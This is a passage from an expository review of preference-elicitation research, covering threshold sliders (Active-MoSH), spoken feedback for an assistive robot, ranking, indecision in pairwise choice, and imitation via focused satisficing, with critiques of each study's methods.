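e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + e^s₃)

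If one set of weights gives the plans scores of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.9, the probability is 27%. If another set gives them −0.9, −0.4 and −0.2, it is 10%. This multiplies the odds of the first set over the second by almost three.

Moving a threshold probably does not imply such a ranking. Suppose the clinician lowers the bladder limit to 560 cGy because she is worried about complications, and the screen shows one plan at 550 and another at 450. The system ranks the plan at 550 first because it is nearer to the new limit, though her worry suggests she would prefer the one at 450. Chen and colleagues argue that plans near the new limit are the most informative about the trade-offs she now faces. That may be right, but she won't necessarily like an informative plan. In their simulations, the system did much worse without this inference, so the inference seems useful overall, even if it is sometimes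 wrong.

### When a limit is only a reading

Treating a soft threshold as a noisy reading is sensible, since the user accepts that plans may miss it, but doing the same with a hard threshold is riskier. Suppose the system estimates the bladder limit at 601 cGy and the clinician lowers it to 561 cGy. If the estimate and her reading each have a standard deviation of 20 cGy, the new estimate is 581 cGy with a standard deviation of about 14 cGy. This implies a 92% chance that her real limit is higher than the one she just set.

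At each step of its search, Active-MoSH draws a set of thresholds from the current distributions, so in this example it would usually search with a looser limit than she asked for. It might find a plan at 575 cGy, which she has ruled out. A developer could use the distribution to guide the search but show the user only plans within her stated limit. That filter would be essential for a limit on dangerous instructions.

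The update also assumes that the user had a fixed target and reported it imprecisely. But people change their targets as they learn what is possible. If the clinician lowers her coverage target from 95% to 93% and then to 91%, the system gives the 93% and 91% readings equal weight. With the same standard deviations as before, its estimate is 92.3%, with about a 2% chance that she wants 91% or less. She may have to move the slider past her actual target to bring the estimate down to it. A version that gave older readings less weight would follow her changing target more closely.

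### Looking just past a limit

A user who narrows her search with thresholds may worry about what she has excluded. Active-MoSH's C-MoSH component loosens one hard threshold slightly and checks whether this would allow a large gain on another criterion.

The near miss D from the earlier example, at (9, 3.9), shows why this is useful. With a harmlessness threshold of 4, the user gets B, at (4, 5). If C-MoSH lowers the threshold to 3.8 for the check, it finds D and can show her that a response a tenth of a point below her limit is five points more helpful. The hard threshold stays in place unless she decides to move it, and she learns how much helpfulness she gives up by keeping it.

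A Lagrange multiplier contains similar information, but a user would have to interpret it as a rate, whereas C-MoSH shows her an example. The example may also help her see how criteria are related, which Huber and Klein found people did not work out for themselves from the options they saw.

Computing a treatment plan takes time, so C-MoSH first estimates which plans are worth the trouble. It uses the expected improvement, the average gain over the current best plan, with losses counted as zero. If a new plan is equally likely to have 97% or 93% coverage and the current best has 95%, the expected improvement is half of 2 points, or 1 point. C-MoSH looks for the plan with the highest expected improvement that still meets the other thresholds. (Chen and colleagues found it difficult to get suitable examples this way, especially in early rounds. They run the search ten times and discard any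 plan that breaks the thresholds or turns out no better than the current best.)

### Choosing magazine covers

Chen and colleagues recruited 21 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to find out how people cope with these thresholds. The workers chose AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein and Barack Obama for the covers of invented magazines. Each magazine needed a different balance of two criteria, realism and colour vividness. A history journal needed a picture that looked like an old photograph, with a realism of about 90 out of 100 and a vividness of about 5. A science magazine for teenagers needed a realism of about 15 and a vividness of about 85.

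Each worker used four methods, one per task. In pairwise choice, they picked the better of two pictures. In full ranking, they ranked all the pictures on the screen, and in partial ranking, only their top three. With Active-MoSH, they used a slider with two handles for each criterion. The instructions explained the hard threshold as "I reject any image below this threshold." Every picture had its two scores printed below it, so the workers could see what a given score looked like.

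They then rated each method on three statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The researchers also timed each answer:

| Measure | Pairwise choice | Partial ranking | Full ranking | Soft and hard thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a lot of mental effort | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Lets me fully express my preferences | 3.20 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 4.25 |
| I trust that my results are optimal | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
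| Average seconds per answer | 2.8 | 16.7 | 11.5 | 9.7 |

People found setting thresholds harder than any of the other methods, and the differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the method was unfamiliar and partly because a slider requires an exact number. But moving a threshold took less time than ranking pictures, so the effort people reported was not simply a matter of time.

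To take part, the workers also had to answer at least three of five quiz questions correctly, and three of the five were about soft and hard thresholds. People who found the idea confusing were therefore less likely to be in the sample. Users of a chat assistant take no quiz, so they might find thresholds harder than 3.75 suggests.

Setting thresholds took effort, but people felt that it let them say what they wanted. They rated it highest for expressiveness, although its lead over partial ranking was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This fits the tasks, since someone who wants a less colourful picture can ask for that with a slider, but someone shown two colourful pictures can only pick one.

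### Did thresholds get people there sooner?

Chen and colleagues measured early progress by the best picture a worker had seen by the second round, as a share of the best available. Thresholds did better than pairwise choice and full ranking, but the differences were barely significant, with adjusted p-values reported as 0.05. The advantage over partial ranking was not significant.

Some of this lead probably came from the set-up. In the first round, workers using thresholds began from a region the researchers had guessed from the task description, and they could make several adjustments before the one-move rule applied. No such head start appears in the instructions for the other methods. People making pairwise choices had also seen at most four pictures by the second round, so they had fewer chances to find a good one.

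The measure of success favours thresholds too, because it scores pictures with the soft-hard utility function. If people judge pictures in some other way, a method that finds high-scoring pictures may not find the ones they like best. The simulations also favour thresholds, because the artificial users had hidden soft and hard thresholds and judged every option by them.

Within those limits, the simulations suggest that the extra effort per answer can be worthwhile. Based on the times in the table, Chen and colleagues counted a threshold adjustment as the effort of three pairwise choices, a full ranking as four and a partial ranking as five. With equal total effort, Active-MoSH with C-MoSH reached 99% of the best utility in the radiotherapy problem, while the other methods reached 77% to 80%. In an engineering problem it also reached 99%, but pairwise choice reached 97%, so answering a larger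 number of easy questions worked almost as well.

### The effect of practice

The workers could do the study twice. Chen and colleagues used only the second attempt for the results on early progress and trust, because the methods were new to the workers, so those results may come from fewer than 21 people.

They also looked for signs of confidence in people's behaviour by dividing the number of the round in which a good picture first appeared by the number of rounds the worker completed. Someone who first sees a good picture in round 4 and stops after round 5 scores 0.8. The idea is that confident people stop soon after finding something good, while others keep searching.

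In the main comparison, thresholds did not score significantly better than the other methods. In a further experiment, people used Active-MoSH four times in a row, and their average score on the last trial was 0.82, significantly higher than for the other methods. In another experiment, the average score was 0.80 with C-MoSH and 0.62 without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that people become more confident once they know the system, and that seeing options just outside their limits helps.

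This measure can favor a slower system. If a system shows a good picture in round 1 and the worker checks one more round, the score is 0.5. If another system takes until round 9 and the worker again checks one more round, the score is 0.9, even though both workers searched for one round longer than they needed to. Fatigue can also make people stop, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison after practice was also uneven, because people had four trials in a row with thresholds but not with the other methods. Practice might have improved their results with those methods too. The experiment does not show whether thresholds feel less tiring after four trials, which matters more for a chat assistant that people use every day. The trust ratings are better evidence of confidence than the stopping measure, since the workers were at least asked about it directly.

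### Three past patients

The clinical test used records of three previously treated patients. An expert had up to 30 minutes to find plans as good as the ones doctors had approved. The test used six criteria, one for the tumour and five for healthy areas.

Chen and colleagues converted all the results so that higher was better, then divided each plan's result on every criterion by the approved plan's result and averaged the ratios. A score of 1 therefore means as good as the approved plan on average. Active-MoSH scored 1.11, full ranking 0.82, and partial ranking and pairwise choice 0.80 each.

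The paper gives the figures on two of the six criteria for one patient:

| Plan | Tumour coverage | Bladder dose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by doctors | 95.6% | 457.8 cGy |
| Found with Active-MoSH | 96.0% | 436.2 cGy |
| Found with pairwise choice | 89.0% | 556.3 cGy |

The plan from pairwise choice falls below the usual 90% minimum for coverage, so the soft-hard utility function would reject it. The pairwise screen showed the dose targets and limits for the bladder, rectum and bowel next to each plan's figures. The expert could see how far each plan was from those targets and limits, but could respond only by choosing between two plans. With six criteria, that choice gives the system little information about what was wrong with either plan.

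This is the most encouraging result for thresholds in the two papers, but also the narrowest. It comes from one expert in a field where targets and limits are already standard, so it cannot show how thresholds work for someone new to them. The score is also a plain average of six ratios, so it weights them equally and lets a high ratio offset a low one. A plan could therefore score above 1 while breaking a hard limit.

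Neither the clinical test nor the study of magazine covers had a group that stated weights. The studies compared thresholds with rankings and choices, so they cannot show whether thresholds are easier than weights. With two criteria, a weight needs one slider handle, while soft and hard thresholds need four, so a weight might well feel easier to set but could still lead to worse pictures. A direct test would give one group a weight slider and another the thresholds, show both the same scored pictures, and compare effort and results.

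The workers were also pursuing goals that somebody else had given them. A brief that asks for "minimal coloration" practically tells the reader where to put the slider. Someone choosing a picture for herself has to discover how much colour she wants, and that is the part of the job on which a study with assigned goals has no evidence. (The trade-off between realism and colour was partly built into the scores as well. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and its instructions said that one score usually falls as the other rises.)

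### Where the first thresholds come from

In the MoSH paper, Chen and colleagues assume that people already know suitable thresholds, and they acknowledge that the initial setup may be hard for those who don't. They suggest interactive adjustment as a remedy, which Active-MoSH later provided. But a user still has to choose initial thresholds. She can correct poor choices, but only one threshold per round. With five criteria she has ten thresholds, so correcting each one once would take ten rounds.

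The researchers often supplied the starting point themselves. They guessed it for the magazine covers. In the clinical test, they set the range of plans to search using a simple version of a set-up procedure from *ALMo* (2026), a planning tool by the same group. *ALMo* has sliders for aims and limits, much like soft and hard thresholds, and calculates starting points in advance so that clinicians have little to enter by hand. A chat assistant could do the same by generating responses to typical prompts and starting each slider at a level that a fair number of them reach.

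A starting point calculated this way shows what is attainable, but not whether it would satisfy the user. As an example of this, the MoSH paper looks for language model settings that make answers both concise and informative, with a soft threshold of 0.6 and a hard threshold of 0.5 on each criterion. Response length determines conciseness, and GPT-4 rates informativeness from 0 to 100.

One prompt asked for three tips for staying healthy. The first sample response gave three clear tips, and GPT-4 rated its informativeness at 50. If that counts as 0.5, the response just meets the hard threshold and has a utility of 0. The second response scored 70, well above the soft threshold. It also gave three tips, but then trailed off into a string of numbered extras in brackets, including a remark about power naps. Many people would prefer the first response. A user who saw both could lower the informativeness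 target, but she would mainly object to the second response's messiness, which no slider controls.

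## Spoken feedback and demonstrations in place of numerical questions

A user can say that an answer is messy even if the system has no slider for messiness. If a language model could turn her remark into a setting, she wouldn't need to state a weight or a threshold. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tried this in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis, for whom extra questions are especially tiring.

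The participants watched videos in which a wheeled robot with an arm fetched things in a kitchen and brought them to the user. The robot had three settings: its speed, how often it announced what it was doing, and how far it stayed from the person. Each setting had a few fixed levels, such as low, medium and high.

### From a remark to a setting

Suppose someone reacts to the video with "that scared me, it's too fast!" A direct translation would be a rule that slows the robot whenever it approaches that person. In pilot tests, translating remarks this way often led to serious logical errors, so Shankar and colleagues added a step. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts the remark and the person's medical background into the categories that occupational therapists use to describe a patient's abilities and needs. It then writes a default level for each setting, with exceptions and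 reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the robot normally keeps a medium distance but stays further away when it comes from the side, because a user who had had a stroke felt uncomfortable with it there.

The model works through the task one phase at a time. It then turns its list into a decision tree for each setting, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot is approaching the user.

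Because a language model may give a different result each time, the system repeats the whole process ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then scores the results for structure. It checks that each question is about one observable fact, that the yes and no branches are distinct, and that every path ends in a permitted level. The system uses the highest-scoring result, or asks a person to review it if none is perfect. GPT-5.1 doesn't check whether the rules match what the user wanted, so a well-formed tree that made the robot faster would pass.

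### Time and workload

Each participant expressed preferences in three ways, in varying order. In a questionnaire, they chose a level for each setting in seven situations. In pairwise comparison, they chose between two configurations of the robot at a time. A complete set of comparisons would have taken 153 choices. For free feedback, they watched the task in phases and said or wrote whatever they liked.

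The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the free feedback 6 minutes 16 seconds. Shankar and colleagues stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes, when people had completed about 41. At that rate, all 153 would have taken almost two hours.

Shankar and colleagues measured effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard survey in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Free feedback had a lower workload than pairwise comparison on every item. Compared with the questionnaire, it had lower mental and physical demand, and people thought they had done better, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Without that person, effort and frustration were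 also lower for free feedback. But if the order of the methods was properly balanced, a few other participants also went straight from comparisons to free feedback, so it is risky to exclude only the one whose ratings least fit the hypothesis.

The advantage over pairwise comparison is convincing, but few designers would ask for all 153 comparisons. Systems that choose each question based on earlier answers need far fewer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these systems are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test one.

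The questionnaire is more relevant to thresholds because it asks people to name a level in words. It was the fastest method and at most slightly more demanding than free feedback. But researchers have to write new questions for every new ability or situation. That is easy for three settings in one kitchen, but a chat assistant would need an endless questionnaire.

### Did the robot get the right settings?

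Two experts compared all 42 preferences that the model had inferred with the resulting decision trees and found no errors. But this tests only the conversion into trees, because a tree based on a misunderstood remark would still match the preference the model had inferred.

Three occupational therapists also checked the interpretation. They rated the model's reasoning, including whether it followed from what the participant had said, and later judged whether the final rules were safe and matched the feedback. The participants reviewed their own rules too, and both groups were largely satisfied. The paper supports this with agreement rates of 86.7% for the participants and 90% for the therapists' check of the rules, but these only measure how often ratings were within a point of each other, so they would be just as high if everyone had found the rules mediocre.

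The researchers could have tested the inferred rules better by counting how often the rules matched the levels each participant had already chosen in the questionnaire, since the rules also give a level for every situation. They say they didn't do this because the comparison data were incomplete and because general rules differ in kind from answers about specific situations. The first reason doesn't apply to the questionnaire, and the second problem seems possible to overcome.

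The study therefore does not show how often a model would misread "not too fast". Participants had just seen the robot move, so "too fast" ruled out a particular speed. Someone who says "not too fast" before seeing anything might mean a low or a medium speed. The model could also apply the remark too widely and slow the robot everywhere when the person minded only its approach. The shortest feedback in the study was four words long. Four words can hardly determine three settings in seven situations, so the model must have filled in the rest.

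A system can catch many of these mistakes by reading the rule back, for example "slow when I approach you, medium otherwise", which the user can correct in a few words. A chat assistant would find it harder to read back a harmlessness score, but it could show the user a response that would barely pass.

### A fixed level or a limit?

The robot's settings are fixed levels, not thresholds. A person who says "too fast" is giving an upper limit, and she would probably accept any lower speed that still got her a warm meal. The system turns that limit into a single speed at which the robot then moves. A threshold would give the same result if the robot otherwise went as fast as possible, because it would move right at the limit.

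The difference matters when settings conflict. Suppose the robot is set to stay far from the user, but the kitchen is so narrow that it can't put a plate within her reach from that distance. A hard threshold would stop the delivery, while a soft one would let the robot come closer. A setting of "high" doesn't show which she wants. The system's firm limits are the ones engineers build into the robot's movements.

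Free-form feedback could supply the missing information, because people can say "never come closer than that" or "I'd rather it didn't". It can also express preferences that thresholds on separate criteria miss. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who likes a fast robot and likes a quiet one, but hates one that is both, because it startles her. Separate limits on speed and noise can't allow fast robots and quiet robots while forbidding those that are both, but she can ask for this in one sentence.

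### Ranking

People who do answer comparison questions may prefer to rank several options. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) had 50 online workers choose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. The workers played a person whose preferences the researchers had described. They spent one minute on each of three methods: choosing between two jobs, inserting each new job into a ranking, and sorting jobs into one best job, some good ones and some bad ones.

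Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute, but only eight to ten with the other two methods. All three methods led them to about equally good jobs. Slightly more people found ranking too much effort, but it was also the most common first choice for real decisions. As with the threshold sliders in Active-MoSH, the method people valued was not the one they found easiest. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that ranking gives people more control and makes it easier to compare a new option with earlier ones.

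Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also used the system, without a time limit, to choose among 75 traffic-light settings based on 11 criteria. Each needed about 20 pairwise questions, compared with 8 and 12 when ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when answering pairwise questions, and both preferred ranking. The sample is tiny, but the experts were pursuing their own goals.

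Sorting into good and bad was the least popular method with the online workers, which surprised Zintgraf and colleagues. This counts against methods that learn thresholds from sorted examples, as ELECTRE TRI can. However, the workers were sorting jobs relative to each other, and people may find it easier to decide whether a single response is acceptable.

### When neither answer is right

Ranking and pairwise choice both assume that people can decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should get a kidney. It found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

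Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, where there are strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where there are hardly any on either side. They add up the weighted reasons for each option separately. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, and has to choose between the full answer A and the refusal C from the earlier example. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores a full point higher on helpfulness and C a full point higher on harmlessness, so the reasons for A add up to 0.6 and those for C to 0.4.

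In one of their simulations, a person is indifferent if the two sums total less than 0.25, and conflicted if the difference between them is less than a quarter of their total. Here the total is 1 and the difference is 0.2, so the user is conflicted. If she has to answer, the system records a preference for A or C, although she may want B, the partial answer that the question left out.

They then simulated people who, when undecided, tossed a coin, followed their most important criterion, or picked the option that most resembled themselves. The weights the system learned were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting choices were only 0.5% to 2.6% worse on average, but the worst single choice lost 17% to 39% of the value at stake, which matters if that choice is a dangerous answer.

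A "can't decide" button helped considerably. In a simulation in which people were undecided more often, the system with the button learned the weights accurately after about 25 questions. When people were forced to choose, its error after 100 questions was still about 11 times as large as with the button. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no further difference, so one button is enough. However, the simulated people pressed it only when they were undecided, and real people may also press it to avoid thinking.

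Flanigan and Si also show that comparing options one case at a time can miss preferences about the overall pattern of decisions. In their example, someone wants to divide goods almost equally between two recipients, with slightly more for the first. She favours the first recipient in every comparison, so the system learns to give that recipient everything. Similarly, a user who wants a joke in slightly more than half of her answers could get one in all of them. She would do better to state the rate she wants, as she would when setting a limit on the share of unsafe answers.

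### Learning from what someone does

Instead of answering questions, a person can show the system what to do. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from such demonstrations. Most methods assume that the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible. *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from Simon's idea that people settle for what is acceptable. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content just to have avoided a crash.

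In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of that work, each criterion is a cost, such as distance from the landing pad, and a landing is acceptable if the weighted sum of its costs is below the demonstrator's threshold. The system isn't given the weights or the threshold and doesn't try to estimate them. It tries to get a lower cost than the demonstration on every criterion. If it succeeds, its weighted sum is lower whatever the weights are, provided none is negative, so if the demonstration was acceptable, the new landing must be too.

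To leave room for error, the system tries to win by a margin. For a cost f in the new landing and d in the demonstration, the penalty on one criterion is

max(0, α(f − d) + 1)

where α sets the size of the margin. The penalty disappears once f is at least 1/α below d. Suppose the demonstration landed 3 units from the pad with a rotation of 4, and α is 1 for both criteria:

| New landing | Distance | Rotation | Distance penalty | Rotation penalty | Total |
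|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precise but spinning | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The spinning landing hits the pad exactly, but its accuracy can't make up for its rotation. The formula is the same as Swait's penalty for missing a soft threshold, without the weighted total, where the threshold is the demonstrated level minus the margin.

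With many demonstrations, the system averages the penalties. Once it beats a clumsy demonstration by the margin on every criterion, that demonstration no longer affects training, so the best ones have the most influence. If 30 of 100 demonstrations still cause a penalty, there is also a guarantee that the system should on average be acceptable for at least 70% of new demonstrations from the same source, assuming, among other things, that training finds the best solution.

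### Acceptability rates

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre program. They measured how often the trained system beat a demonstration on every criterion, and divided this by how often one demonstration beat another on every criterion. A score above 1 means the system beat demonstrations more often than a randomly chosen demonstration did. The table compares their main version with three other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, GAIL trains a system to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator, and this version of T-REX learns weights for the same criteria from ranked demonstrations.

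| Task | Focused satisficing | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | T-REX with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 2.64 | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0.00 |
| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopping robot | 1.63 | 0.00 | 6.40 | 0.00 |
| Running robot | 1.93 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| Walking robot | 1.44 | 8.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Focused satisficing is the only method that scored above 1 on every task, though others scored much higher on some. Shah and colleagues explain the zeros for learned weights by noting that a system that minimises an estimated total cost often concentrates on a few criteria and lets the rest reach unacceptable levels. However, the measure favours their own method because it counts only cases where a method wins on every criterion. On the hopping robot, T-REX with learned weights got the best score in the task itself.

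The actual rates behind these ratios were also low. Behavioural cloning scored 8.73 on the walking robot, and no rate can exceed 100%, so one demonstration can have beaten another at most 11% of the time. The 1.44 for focused satisficing therefore means that it beat at most about 16% of demonstrations on every criterion. The person might accept many of the other attempts too, but the method can't guarantee it.

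Nobody asked a demonstrator whether the results were acceptable, and in these five tests nobody could have, because the demonstrator was a program. For the lunar lander game, however, Shah and colleagues collected demonstrations from human non-experts using a game controller. The main version of focused satisficing scored 193 points on average, compared with 173 for them, and all the rival methods had negative scores. But the four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so success with human demonstrations depended heavily on which version was used.

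A system can also score as acceptable and still fail the task. One version learned its own criteria from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. With the program's demonstrations, it had the highest acceptability score of all methods on the lunar lander, 2.24, but averaged −269 points in the game, while the demonstrations averaged 113. One possible reason is that costs add up over time. Suppose each step before a successful landing has a cost of 10. A demonstration that lands after four such steps has a total cost of 40, while a crash after three has a total of only 30, so the system would prefer crashing early to landing. Shah and colleagues describe this problem and artificially lengthen short attempts to counter it.

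### What people can do and what they would accept

A demonstration shows what a person finds acceptable only if she had a choice. A novice may land badly because she can't do better, and she might be unhappy with a robot that landed only slightly more smoothly. Focused satisficing helps by giving her best attempts more influence, but even these may still fall short of what she wants.

A demonstration can also set the threshold too high. Suppose a user would accept any response with a harmlessness score of at least 4, but the sample answer she writes scores 4 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness. A response that scores 9 on helpfulness and 4.5 on harmlessness would suit her much better, but the method treats it as unacceptable because it scores lower than her sample on harmlessness.

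People don't attend equally to everything they demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife and avoids the stove, but forgets to keep the blade away from people. She didn't deliberately choose the distance between the blade and people in her demonstration. They propose that the robot identify such neglected criteria and ask about them by showing her two movements and telling her which criterion to look at.

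They tested this with 12 people who answered questions about a robot arm carrying coffee. Naming the criterion reduced the NASA-TLX workload and helped the system learn the intended weights. Better-chosen questions also improved learning but did not change the workload. Merker and colleagues compared these results with those from another 12 people, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people with paralysis would be unable to give demonstrations of this kind.

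Some participants disliked being told what to look at. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named criterion over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations, answers about one criterion also gave the system little information about how to weigh it against the rest. That is a drawback for learning weights, but setting a threshold on one criterion requires less information. After watching the robot carry the knife past her, the user would only have to say whether it had stayed far enough away.
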